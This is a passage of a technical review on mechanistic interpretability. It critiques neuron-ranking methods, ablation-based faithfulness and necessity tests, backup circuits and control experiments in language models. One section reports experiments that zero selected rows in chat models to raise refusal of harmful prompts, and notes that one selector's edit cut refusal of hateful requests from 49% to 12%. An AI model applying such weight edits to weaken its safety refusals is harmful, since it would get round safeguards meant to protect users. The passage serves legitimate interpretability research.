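The strongest agreement was between two selectors that performed badly. In the same model, the sets of lowest-ranked attention rows under Wanda and mean activation had a Jaccard index of 0.91, compared with 0.50 for LRP and integrated gradients. For MLP rows, the figures were 0.70 and 0.49. Wanda and mean activation both depend on activation size, which is enough to explain why they agree. (Eswar and colleagues also report an average of about 0.63 to 0.68 among the attribution-based selectors, but two of the three pairs include the consensus, which is made from the other two.)

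### How much the perplexities show

Eswar and colleagues summarise each selector by subtracting the low-end perplexity from the high-end one. They argue that this cancels the general damage from zeroing rows, which affects both ends. But damage to perplexity isn't additive, and the more damaged model determines almost the whole difference. LRP has the largest difference in the table, about 8.3 million, which would hardly change if LRP's low-end perplexity were 100,000 instead of 830.

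The large numbers mean little. Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 possible tokens, so any perplexity above that is worse than guessing uniformly. Random selection should give a difference near zero, but in Gemma it gave about −3 billion, more than a thousand times the size of LRP's difference. When 5% of the rows in Llama-3.1-8B were zeroed, the two random arms had perplexities of 5,647 and 101, even though neither ranking contained any information.

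Dividing the perplexities, as in the last column, is better because it compares average losses. By that measure, LRP falls behind integrated gradients and the consensus, but all three remain far ahead of the other selectors. On eight standard benchmarks, however, LRP was slightly less accurate than random selection. Mean accuracy was 0.671 for the intact model. Zeroing the lowest 30% reduced it to 0.383 when ranked by integrated gradients and 0.292 when ranked by LRP, compared with 0.316 for random selection.

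Much of LRP's advantage in perplexity also comes from picking suitable layers. When Eswar and colleagues kept LRP's number of rows in each layer but chose the rows at random, the low-end perplexity was 459, better than the 830 from LRP's own rows. Random rows also did better in Qwen, with 649 against LRP's 724. For integrated gradients, the choice of rows mattered a great deal. Perplexity was 97.8 with the method's own rows and 1,301 with random rows in the same layers.

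A researcher looking for a mechanism cares more about the top of a ranking, where the methods differ less clearly in the audit. Zeroing the top 5% of rows by mean activation raised the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B to 715,000, slightly higher than zeroing the top 5% by integrated gradients did (653,000). Both methods found rows that the model needs for ordinary text, but that is not evidence about any particular behaviour.

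### Rows that two methods agree or disagree about

Eswar and colleagues also zeroed only the rows that both LRP and integrated gradients placed in their lowest 30%. Perplexity was 10.7 in Llama-3.1-8B, almost the same as in the intact model, and 20.9 in Qwen, up from 18.6. Zeroing the rows that only LRP placed there gave 28.0 in Llama and 63.1 in Qwen. The consensus ranking gave higher perplexity than either set of rows, at 66.1 in Llama and 187 in Qwen.

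At the top of the ranking, the disputed rows also did more damage than the agreed rows. Eswar and colleagues therefore conclude that rows on which the methods disagree carry a stronger causal signal than those on which they agree. But the two sets don't seem to be the same size. The methods share about two thirds of their lowest 30% of rows, so the agreed rows should make up about 20% of all rows and those unique to one method about 10%. At 10%, the consensus ranking has a perplexity of 16.2, which is better than the 28.0 for LRP's disputed rows. At the top of the ranking, every perplexity in the Llama comparison is over a million, so the extra damage there means little.

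The result for the agreed rows is more promising, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the audit. The lowest 5% of the consensus ranking should lie almost entirely within the agreed set, and zeroing that 5% alone raised perplexity to 12.6. Zeroing the whole agreed set, which should be about four times as large, would then have done less damage than zeroing this part of it. This is possible, but the agreed set may also have been much smaller than the 30% cut-off suggests. Until someone repeats the comparison with equal set sizes, it doesn't support preferring either agreed or disputed rows.

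### Two nearly separate edits that both install refusal

A general language test cannot show whether a ranking finds the units behind one behaviour, so Eswar and colleagues repeated the audit on refusal in four chat-tuned models. For *f*, they used the logits of words that begin a refusal minus the logits of words that begin a compliant answer. They scored each row on 64 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They ranked a row high if it pushed towards compliance more on the harmful prompts than on the harmless ones, and penalised it if it was important for ordinary text. They then zeroed the top rows and counted refusals on 500 new harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones.

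For each method and type of harm, they usually tried 36 combinations of set size and penalty. They considered only combinations that kept refusals of harmless prompts to at most 10% and perplexity to at most 100, and reported the one with the most refusals of harmful prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised refusal of hateful requests from 49% to 82% with LRP and to 84% with integrated gradients. Mean activation, which ignores *f*, lowered it to 12%.

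The top 1% of rows ranked by LRP and the top 1% ranked by integrated gradients had a Jaccard index of only 3% to 6% in every combination of model and type of harm. Eswar and colleagues describe this as 3 to 6 shared rows out of every 100, but for two sets of equal size, that index means about 6 to 11 shared rows per 100, compared with 1 expected by chance. The actual edits zeroed between 0.5% and 15% of the rows, so their overlap may differ somewhat from these figures.

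Both edits worked even though the sets of rows they removed overlapped little. Eswar and colleagues infer that refusal is in a "redundant subspace" where many sets of rows are enough to produce it. They are right that there are many ways to install refusal, but this doesn't show that the model has several copies of a refusal mechanism. Both edits remove rows that promote compliance, and if removing either set stops the model from complying, compliance may need both sets.

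The two sets could be successive stages of the same computation. In Llama-3.1-8B, 44% of the rows LRP selected for hateful requests were in the last third of the layers, while 40% of those selected by integrated gradients were in the first third. That can't be the whole explanation, because in Qwen both methods favoured early layers but their overlap was no higher.

### The layer-matched control

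Eswar and colleagues checked whether the particular rows mattered by comparing the LRP edits in Llama-3.1-8B with three random edits for each type of harm. Each random edit zeroed the same number of rows in every layer.

| Type of harm | Rows zeroed | Refusal, LRP rows | Refusal, random rows (average) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 0.814 | 0.274 | 0.54 |
| Crime | 2% | 0.926 | 0.264 | 0.66 |
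| Adult content | 1% | 0.498 | 0.043 | 0.46 |
| Medical | 10% | 0.768 | 0.003 | 0.77 |
| Legal | 10% | 0.560 | 0.005 | 0.56 |

The gains of 0.46 to 0.77 are too large to be explained by the choice of layers, but they aren't increases over the unedited model. That model already refused 49% of hateful requests. The LRP edit raised this rate by about 33 percentage points, and the random edits lowered it.

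The biggest gain may be the least informative, because zeroing 10% of the rows badly damaged the model even when LRP selected them. Perplexity rose to between 40 and 52, and accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell to about zero. Random rows probably did more damage, since nothing protected the rows needed for ordinary text. A model that can't write coherent sentences can't write a coherent refusal, so a refusal rate of 0.003 may be weak evidence of a specific effect on refusal. The results for hate, crime and adult content are more convincing because only 1% or 2% of the rows were zeroed. Even so, the control covers only one model, one attribution method and three random draws per type of harm.

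The rows are not interchangeable with random ones, but the edits were less specific than this control suggests, with effects well beyond the target behaviour. On a test of harmless prompts that look harmful, the attribution-based edits raised refusal from about 30% to between 57% and 88%. The edits for hate and crime also lowered accuracy on the maths problems by 22 to 34 percentage points.

The audit also does not establish necessity. That would require ablating the rows that produce refusal in the unedited model and checking whether refusal disappears. Both edits work, so neither method's list is unique.

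### When to rely on agreement and when to ignore disagreement

Agreement is most useful for choosing what to test. In the earlier Llama example, a mask and a ranking shared 60 of the model's 458,752 neurons. Ablating each of the 60 on 100 prompts takes 6,000 forward passes, whereas ablating every neuron this way would take about 46 million. The shared neurons are a sensible place to start, even if many turn out not to matter.

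Researchers should ablate the neurons that only one method selected as well as those that both selected, because the overlap can leave out a redundant neuron or a whole stage of the computation. If the neurons that only one method selected have little effect under the same tests, including when ablated as a group, the disagreement is probably harmless. Harmless disagreement is common near the cut-off, where a small change in score can move a neuron in or out.

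Disagreement is also harmless when the two complete sets pass the same tests and the researcher claims only that each set is enough to produce the behavior. For example, either of the redundant neurons A and B is enough to produce "are". The disagreement does matter if the researcher claims that A is *the* mechanism, because B is a counterexample.

It is more worrying when one set passes an intervention and the other fails, because one method may have gone wrong. Averaging the lists would hide the failure. A badly set optimiser can cause such a failure. Arora and colleagues found that Adam with default settings ranked known arithmetic neurons no better than chance. The better method can also change with the model. For installing refusal, integrated gradients did better than LRP in nine of ten comparisons on the two smallest Llama models, but the methods were about even on Llama-3.1-8B and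 Qwen3-8B. A method's success on one model is therefore weak evidence that its list for another is reliable.

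## Testing the selected neurons by intervention

A ranking or mask can only identify a set of candidate neurons. Researchers can test whether the set is sufficient for the behaviour by replacing the activations of all other neurons, and whether it is necessary by replacing the activations of the set itself. The two tests often give different results, and both results depend on the replacement values.

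### The tests, worked through on one set

As before, *f* is the logit of the correct verb minus that of the incorrect one, here averaged over prompts. Write *f*(M) for its value in the intact model M, *f*(S) for its value after replacing everything outside the selected set S, *f*(M∖S) for its value after replacing only S, and *f*(∅) for its value after replacing everything. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the paper behind the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define

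faithfulness = [*f*(S) − *f*(∅)] / [*f*(M) − *f*(∅)]

A score of 1 means that S on its own gives the intact model's value, and 0 means that S adds nothing to a model with every activation replaced. In their study of the neuron basis, Arora and colleagues pair this with

completeness = [*f*(M∖S) − *f*(∅)] / [*f*(M) − *f*(∅)]

A good set S scores 0 on completeness, despite the name, because none of the behaviour should remain once S is removed. Subtracting this score from 1 gives a measure of necessity, the share of the behaviour that disappears.

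Sufficiency starts from the comparison prompt *x*′ and copies in only S's activations from the original prompt *x*. With *f* measuring the same pair of verbs throughout,

sufficiency = [*f*(*x*′ with S from *x*) − *f*(*x*′)] / [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)]

A sufficiency test resembles a faithfulness test, except that the neurons outside S recompute their values instead of staying fixed at replacement values. Later neurons outside S can therefore pass on the signal from S, so a few neurons early in the network can be sufficient without being faithful.

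In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed two stricter tests that also remove parts of the set. Their version of completeness requires |*f*(S∖K) − *f*(M∖K)| to be small for every subset K of S, so that the set and the whole model respond similarly when the same neurons are removed. Minimality requires that, for every neuron *v* in S, there is a subset K of the other neurons in S for which |*f*(S∖K) − *f*(S∖(K ∪ {*v*}))| is large, meaning that removing *v* has a large effect once K has been removed.

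The invented model with the redundant neurons A and B needs two more neurons to show all of this. Suppose that A, B, E and Z all have activation 1 after a plural subject and 0 after a singular one, and that the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" equals

4 × min(A + B, 1) + E − 2.5

This gives 2.5 after a plural subject and −2.5 after a singular one. Z has no effect. The table shows the results of testing three sets on a plural prompt, with replacements taken from the singular prompt.

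| Test | {A, E} | {A, B, E} | {A, B, E, Z} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (ideal 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Normalised completeness (ideal 0) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Necessity (ideal 1) | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficiency (ideal 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest gap over subsets K (ideal 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimal | Yes | Yes | No, Z never matters |

Keeping A and E while replacing B leaves the output at 2.5, so {A, E} is perfectly faithful. When A and E are replaced instead, B still produces "are" on its own. The output falls only to 1.5, a loss of 1 out of a possible 5, so necessity is 0.2. The same problem appears in the subset test when K is A alone, because the full model still has B but {A, E} has no substitute for A.

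A test of minimality also has to cover subsets of the selected neurons. Removing A from {A, B, E} doesn't change the output, which would make A look unnecessary, but removing A after B has been removed lowers the output by 4.

### Backups in a real circuit

Wang and colleagues encountered this problem in GPT-2 small. They studied sentences that name two people, repeat one of the names and should end with the other. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". They traced this behavior to a circuit of 26 attention heads, including three "name movers" that copy the correct name to the output. Ablating all three reduced the logit difference between the names by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers included eight of these backup heads in the circuit.

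The intact model's logit difference was 3.56, and the finished circuit kept 87% of it. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right name's logit, came within 0.1 of the intact model, so it is the better circuit if judged by faithfulness alone. But it is less complete, and when the researchers ablated random subsets or whole classes of heads, the full model did much better than the simpler circuit.

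The larger circuit passed those checks but failed a harder one. There are too many subsets of 26 heads to test them all, so Wang and colleagues also built subsets one head at a time, aiming to make the gap as large as possible. The largest gap they found was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The subsets that produced such large gaps mixed several kinds of heads, and the researchers could not say what these subsets had in common.

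A more direct way to find backups is to remove the known components first and then see which others have become important. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablate each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once with the three name movers removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. In the invented model, B's effect would grow from 0 to 4 once A was removed, while Z's would stay at 0. They also prove that no score based only on a component's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact model can always distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

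In the replication, ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28 from 2.57. Ablating the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The method ranked a documented backup above another candidate head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best attribution score from the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when the starting point was other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage. Adding the heads the method found to the incomplete circuit cut the circuit's incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24.

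That still leaves half the gap, and the method needs two forward passes per candidate on every prompt, which is a lot of computation for hundreds of thousands of neurons. A faster version compares gradient-based scores before and after the removal, and it did almost as well on the same heads (94%). It would be sensible to try this version on neurons, though Gong and colleagues worked only with heads.

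### What each kind of replacement removes

Zero ablation removes everything a neuron contributes, including the part that is the same on every prompt. Wang and colleagues point out that later layers may rely on that constant part, and they found the results of zero ablation noisy. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) similarly notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component.

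Mean ablation removes only what varies across the reference prompts, but many neurons may never all have their average activations at once on real text. Resampling gives each neuron a value it takes on some prompt, but the neurons inside and outside the set then reflect different prompts. Resampling also brings in the other prompt's answer, so it can switch the model's output to the opposite verb instead of leaving the two verbs about equally likely.

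The choice can reverse the conclusion. The next table shows results for {A, E} from the invented model again, now averaged over equal numbers of singular and plural prompts, with *f* always favouring the correct verb.

| Replacement | Value given to an ablated neuron | Faithfulness | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Mean of both kinds of prompt | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Resampling from the paired prompt | 1 after a singular subject, 0 after a plural one | 0.6 | 0.6 |

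The set looks faithful but unnecessary with zero ablation, and moderately good on both tests with the other two methods. This is because these neurons are already at zero after a singular subject, so zero ablation never changes a singular prompt's activations. Resampling gives B its plural value of 1, and the model then writes "are" after a singular subject even though A and E are untouched. Either neuron is enough to produce "are", so both must be off for the model to produce "is".

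Mean ablation creates a stranger state, in which A and B are both 0.5 and sum to 1. A model with every neuron ablated then strongly favours "are" after every subject, and looks undecided only when its results are averaged over singular and plural prompts. Reporting the two kinds of prompt separately would reveal both problems.

The choice of prompts used to compute a mean activation also matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name appears twice, which the circuit has to detect. They averaged within each sentence template so that grammatical roles lined up. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) similarly computes a separate average for MLP neurons at each token position, using pairs of numbers that do not appear in the evaluation.

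The baseline for its faithfulness score ablates all attention heads and MLP neurons, but the test of a circuit leaves every head and the first 16 layers of neurons intact. Even an empty set of neurons would therefore get credit for whatever those intact parts contribute. A fairer baseline *f*(∅) would ablate only the neurons that could be selected for the circuit. The study also presents the score as a test of both necessity and sufficiency, although it never ablates the circuit itself.

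In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) measured how much such choices affect the faithfulness scores of Wang and colleagues' circuit. Resampling gave lower faithfulness than mean ablation. Ablating connections gave higher scores than ablating whole heads, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than sparing the positions named in the circuit. Some combinations of choices gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%. Using more prompts to compute the average also gave higher faithfulness.

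They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Under zero ablation, the circuit must also work out that a name should come next, while under mean ablation over similar sentences, that is already given and the circuit only has to work out which name. A tiny transformer compiled from a known program gives an exact example. One of its connections carries only the positions of tokens, which are the same for every input. The correct circuit can omit this connection under resampling, which preserves the position information, but must include it under zero ablation, which destroys it. A neuron mask trained with one kind of replacement and tested with another may therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the quality of the search.

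A high score under harsh ablation can also mislead. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) tested sets of attention heads by zeroing all the others. In one Llama model, keeping only a comparison set labelled "Near-zero" preserved more accuracy on several languages than keeping only the proposed circuit. Yet zeroing the comparison set did much less damage than zeroing the circuit. The study attributes this to redundancy in the behaviour or to interference from the zeroed heads.

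*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation against the concern that it creates unnatural activations. The researchers argue that a strange state outside the circuit matters only if the circuit depends on it, and that it should then hurt performance much more often than help. They also checked that ablating the circuit destroyed the behaviour. They acknowledge that causal scrubbing, a stricter test based on resampling, was much harder to pass.

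*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless if later layers respond as usual, and harmful if the unnatural activations trigger a computation the model does not normally perform. To study the harmful kind, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) modifies real models by adding pathways that have no effect on the benchmark's ordinary prompts. An intervention that works through one of these pathways gives the expected answer by a route the model was not using. The defence of mean ablation is plausible for testing a single circuit but weaker for comparing two, since the same unnatural activations may hurt one more than the other.

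### Why one set size is not enough

A faithfulness of 1 at a single set size can be a coincidence. If a set leaves out half the neurons that support the right verb and all the neurons that oppose it, the two omissions may cancel. Adding more neurons can then move the score away from 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in Pythia-70M with a faithfulness of 3.48 on one type of ambiguous sentence, meaning its logit difference was far above the full model's. As the circuit grew, faithfulness approached 1, but not steadily.

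Errors can also cancel between prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the 26-head circuit matched GPT-2 on average but not on many individual prompts. A few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, which happens when the intact model's logit difference is close to zero. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 98%, but averaging the two percentages gives 538%. A reader can't tell from either figure that the circuit's logit difference is 25% too small on the first prompt and ten times the model's on the second.

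The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark therefore scores a whole curve. Let *F*(*k*) be the faithfulness of the set that a method selects when it may keep a fraction *k* of the units. The two main scores are

- the integrated circuit performance ratio, CPR = ∫ *F*(*k*) d*k*
- the integrated circuit–model distance, CMD = ∫ |1 − *F*(*k*)| d*k*

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. CPR is the area under the curve, and higher is better. It rewards a method for finding units that help the behaviour. CMD is the area between the curve and the line at 1, with an ideal value of 0, so it penalises a set for exceeding the intact model as well as for falling short. A claim to have found the model's mechanism corresponds to CMD, since the mechanism includes neurons that work against the answer. In practice, the benchmark measures *F* at ten fractions (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%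 and 100%) and joins the points with straight lines.

A random ordering usually has a faithfulness near 0 until it keeps almost everything, but every ordering scores 1 at 100% because nothing is ablated. The area under the straight line from 0 at 50% to 1 at 100% is ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, so a random ordering has a CPR of about 0.25, as Arora and colleagues point out in *Matryoshka attribution*. The same reasoning gives a CMD of about 0.75, which is consistent with the 0.68 to 0.75 that Mueller and colleagues measured for random circuits.

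CPR depends very little on how small sets perform, because the range from 0.1% to 1% makes up less than a hundredth of the horizontal axis, while the range from 50% to 100% makes up half. In Llama-3.1-8B, even the smallest fraction, 0.1%, is about 459 neurons at one token position, more than twice the roughly 200 that were enough for subject-verb agreement.

Arora and colleagues introduced compactness to fix this. Let *A*(*k*) be the share of prompts on which the model still gives the right answer a higher logit than the comparison answer. Compactness is the average height of *A* when the horizontal axis is logarithmic:

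compactness = Σ (log *k*ᵢ₊₁ − log *k*ᵢ) × ½[*A*(*k*ᵢ) + *A*(*k*ᵢ₊₁)] / (log *k*ₙ − log *k*₁)

where *k*₁ is the smallest size tested and *k*ₙ the largest. The range from 0.1% to 1% now counts for a third of the score. Since *A* cannot exceed 1, a huge logit difference at one size can no longer make up for failure at another.

The table shows all three scores for invented curves at the benchmark's ten sizes. We assume that *A* is 0 wherever faithfulness is 0, and that *A* is 1 wherever faithfulness is at least 1.

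| Curve | CPR | CMD | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness 1 at every size | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| Random: 0 up to 50%, then 1 at 100% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Overshooting: 0 up to 10%, 4 at 20% and 50%, then 1 at 100% | 2.65 | 1.95 | 0.28 |

The overshooting method fails completely at every size up to a tenth of the model, yet its CPR is more than twice that of a perfect method. Its CMD is worse than random. Compactness reveals the failure at small sizes but does not detect the overshoot, because it does not measure how strongly the model favours an answer. A researcher who wants to claim to have found a small, accurate mechanism should report the curve itself, or at least both CMD and compactness.

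The benchmark also illustrates why a set has to be tested as a whole. Mueller and colleagues replaced connections one at a time to measure their exact effects on the name task, then built circuits from the connections with the largest effects. These circuits had an excellent CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where integrated gradients had 0.01 to 0.02. The exact method is slow, so they had to use fewer prompts for it, which may explain part of the failure. But they note that individual effects may not predict the effect of ablating many connections together. The type of replacement mattered here too. In GPT-2, the plain gradient method had a CMD of 0.03 when it used resampling, as the evaluation did, and 0.29 when it used means.

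### The agreement circuit in Pythia

Yao and colleagues (October 2026) make one of the better-tested claims about a small set of neurons, in a study of subject-verb agreement. They used attribution only to propose candidates, then accepted a set based on interventions. They used 400 pairs of prompts, such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors", to find neurons and 192 other pairs to evaluate them.

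They measured necessity by replacing the set's activations with their averages and dividing the resulting drop in *f* by the intact model's *f*. This assumes that a model with no information about the subject's number would have no preference between the verbs. Their sufficiency score is the one defined above. They avoided faithfulness because it is hard to say what the complement of a single component should include.

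To track how many neurons the model needed during training, they defined *k*₅₀ as the smallest number of top-ranked neurons for which necessity and sufficiency are both at least 50%. They tested only set sizes that were powers of two and interpolated between them, so the counts are estimates. Requiring both scores is stricter than what most studies do, but a set can still pass without including a backup neuron. In the invented model, {A, E} would pass with 60% on each score, even though it omits the backup, B.

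They applied this to ten versions of Pythia-410m, trained from different random seeds, and to the one available run of Pythia-1b. Every model had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000. After that, accuracy changed little, but *k*₅₀ at the subject usually kept falling until about halfway through training. In two of the ten seeds, it later jumped back up when the training loss spiked. The attention heads that carried the information also changed, and no model had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end. A set of neurons identified at one checkpoint may therefore not describe a later version of the same model, even if the behaviour looks identical.

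Yao and colleagues built a smaller circuit for the final Pythia-1b model, partly by hand. They started with 21 neurons, most of them from the ranking and a few from another method, and removed three that made little difference. Ten of the remaining 18 are at the subject, in layers 1 to 12. These ten are highly active on plural subjects, and about as active on singular subjects as on non-nouns. Head 7 in layer 13 carries the information to the last token, where the other eight neurons, in layers 14 and 15, affect the choice of verb, though some of them work against the correct one.

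| Components in Pythia-1b | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The head alone | 67% | 68% |
| The head and 18 neurons | 78% | 83% |
| The head and all neurons in the same layers and positions | 83% | 88% |

The circuit does almost as well as the last row with about one six-thousandth of the neurons. But the head alone accounts for most of both scores, so the table is stronger evidence for the head than for the 18 neurons. The neurons at the subject act largely through that head, so their effects overlap with the head's, and the 11 and 15 points that the neurons add don't measure what they do on their own.

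The circuit also had to work on sentences that the researchers had not used to find it.

| Sentences | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original type | "The guard near the doctors" | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | "The guard that liked the doctor" | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | "The guard that the doctor liked" | 76% | 80% |
| No distractor | "The guard" | 67% | 78% |
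| Wikipedia text | "The origins of Imagism" | 73% | 82% |

The row for the 80 Wikipedia sentences is the most convincing, since these sentences vary much more than the templates. The researchers wrote a version of each sentence by hand with the opposite grammatical number. The circuit also worked with new subjects, new verbs and most small changes to the template, but it failed when an adverb such as "often" came before the verb. The last eight neurons may therefore depend on the kind of word that precedes the verb.

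Yao and colleagues say this is not the complete agreement mechanism. A second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry the subject's number. They left out the first MLP layer at the subject because ablating it damages the model in general, but they suspect the model first works out the number there. They claim to have found one main route from the subject to the verb, and the evidence for that claim is good.

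### When the score picks the worse circuit

Researchers often use faithfulness both to choose between candidate sets and to test the chosen one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether this choice is reliable. They compared circuits of the same size so that a larger circuit could not score higher just by keeping more of the model. Their circuits consist mostly of connections between components, not neurons.

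They measured each circuit's faithfulness and held-out behaviour. Faithfulness was the negative KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the intact model's on 100 validation prompts, so higher is better. They measured held-out behaviour on 100 other prompts, always under resampling, usually as how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with higher faithfulness has worse held-out behaviour.

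The circuits came from four discovery methods, each run with 30 seeds on four tasks in pretrained models. The rates below are for faithfulness measured with resampling.

| Discovery method | How it selects connections | Pairs misranked | Average loss in held-out behaviour when misranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Difference × gradient | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | Integrated gradients | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
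| ACDC | Direct replacement, one connection at a time | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | Learned mask | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

The losses are small. A difference of one percentage point is one prompt out of a hundred, and a different sample of prompts could reverse many of these pairs. Faithfulness also measures something different from held-out behaviour. A small change in probability can switch an answer when two options are nearly tied, while a large change elsewhere may leave every answer the same. Geng and colleagues found similar rates with two other faithfulness scores, based on logit and probability differences.

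The results for other kinds of replacement are harder to dismiss. In a separate experiment, the researchers skipped discovery and made candidate circuits by swapping components in and out of published ones. One task was Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 has to complete a range of years with a year later than the first. Faithfulness misranked 4.4% of pairs under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation, which is worse than chance. The average loss in the misranked pairs was 25.5 points. But zero ablation isn't always the worst choice. On the name task, it misranked 19.5% of pairs, while mean ablation misranked 24.7%.

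Their explanation is "context distortion". Ablation changes the signals that a circuit's components receive from the rest of the model, so the circuit that works best with the altered signals may not be the one that best reproduces the model's behaviour. To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs in which the error persisted on new prompts and the loss was at least half a point. They then restored some of the intact model's signals outside both circuits and checked whether faithfulness now ranked the pair correctly. They tried up to 50 random selections of signals for each pair, and counted a success only if the same selection also worked on held-out prompts.

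Restoring some of the altered signals reversed the wrong ranking in 96 of the 100 cases. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough. The altered signals therefore affect which circuit ranks higher. But 50 attempts gave the search many chances to succeed, so the result would be more informative if compared with how often the same search turns a correct ranking into a wrong one. Restored signals may also supply information that the circuit could not have computed, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge.

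The larger difficulty is that held-out behaviour, the standard of comparison, is itself an intervention score, because the researchers measure it with everything outside the circuit resampled. The jump from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than therefore shows only that zero ablation and resampling rank circuits differently. Someone who thought zero ablation was the better test could attribute the difference to resampling instead. When both scores use resampling, both measurements place both circuits in the same kind of distorted context, so distortion cannot be the only reason that the rankings disagree.

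Geng and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim a failure to rank circuits by behaviour, not a failure to identify the true mechanism. Even so, a researcher choosing between two sets of neurons can repeat the comparison on new prompts under zero, mean and resampling ablation. If the type of ablation changes which set scores higher, a higher score is not a good reason to call either set the mechanism.

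## Control experiments: random neurons, nonsense tasks and untrained networks

An intervention score means little without a comparison. If ablating 50 neurons makes a model choose the wrong verb, ablating any other 50 might do the same. If a mask preserves the right verb, training a mask the same way might also produce the right verb in a model that never learned grammar. Each control repeats the experiment with one thing changed. If the result stays the same, a less interesting explanation is enough.

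| Control | Explanation it can rule out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random set of equal size | Any damage of this extent has the same effect | Only the depth of the neurons matters |
| Random set with the same number in each layer | Only depth matters | Any very active neurons in those layers would do |
| Set matched on activation and correlation | Any active neurons would do | The neurons are needed for all text |
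| Same set, other tasks | General damage | The set fits accidents of the prompts |
| Same set, held-out prompts | Overfitting to particular prompts | A shortcut works on every prompt of this kind |
| Same search, nonsense target | The search can produce almost any behaviour | The search combined real parts in a new way |
| Same search, untrained weights | The architecture and the search are enough | The same as for a nonsense target |

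Nonsense targets and untrained weights matter most for learned masks, because training a mask searches for any set that gives the desired output.

### Random sets and matched sets

Random sets of equal size are the easiest control to beat. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) compared published circuits with random subnetworks and found that the circuits were far from random, although they did not strictly meet its idealised criteria and some contained unnecessary parts. It also found that measuring the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

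A comparison with random neurons can be too easy to pass if the two sets differ in depth. Of the 18 neurons in Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit, eight are in the last two of Pythia-1b's 16 layers, close to the output. A random set of 18 would have only about two there. A layer-matched control removes this difference, and Eswar and colleagues used one to show that the choice of rows mattered for refusal. The control should also exclude the selected units. If an edit zeroes 10% of each layer, a random draw of the same size will otherwise contain about a tenth of them.

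Ablating the selected neurons may do more damage than ablating random ones simply because it changes the layer's output more. Ablating a neuron changes that output by |*v* − *v*′| times the length of the neuron's column in *W*₂, where *v* is its activation and *v*′ the replacement value, so very active neurons tend to cause larger changes. To check, one can ablate a different neuron from the same layer in place of each selected one, choosing neurons whose ablation changes the output by a similar amount on the same prompts.

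Matching neurons one by one still doesn't match the correlations between them. Suppose that each of ten neurons is active on a tenth of the prompts, that ablating it lowers *f* by 1 on those prompts, and that the model's answer changes once *f* has fallen by more than 5. Ablating all ten changes 10% of the answers if they are active on the same prompts, but none if no two are active on the same prompt. A control set should therefore match the correlations between the selected neurons as well as their individual activations.

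### How many random sets to draw

With *n* random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), which occurs when the selected set beats them all. Eswar and colleagues used three random edits for each type of harm, so the p-value for any one type cannot be below 0.25. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 random sets, and 0.01 requires at least 99.

A few random draws can also miss rare but severe damage. Suppose one neuron in 1,000 is essential for all text. A random set of 50 neurons would contain an essential neuron about 5% of the time. Three such sets would all miss the essential neurons 86% of the time, and random ablation would look harmless. Among a hundred sets, about five would contain an essential neuron.

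Because the results can be this lopsided, it is better to plot every draw, or give the median with the 5th and 95th percentiles, than to report only an average. The standard error is a poor substitute because it measures how precisely the average is known, and it shrinks with more draws even though individual sets vary as much as before. The range of five draws is also less informative than it looks, since a sixth draw has a one in three chance of falling outside it.

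About 100 random sets is a reasonable minimum when each one needs only forward passes. With 100 sets, the true share of random sets above the estimated 95th percentile could plausibly be from 2% to 9%. With 1,000 sets, the range narrows to about 4–6%.

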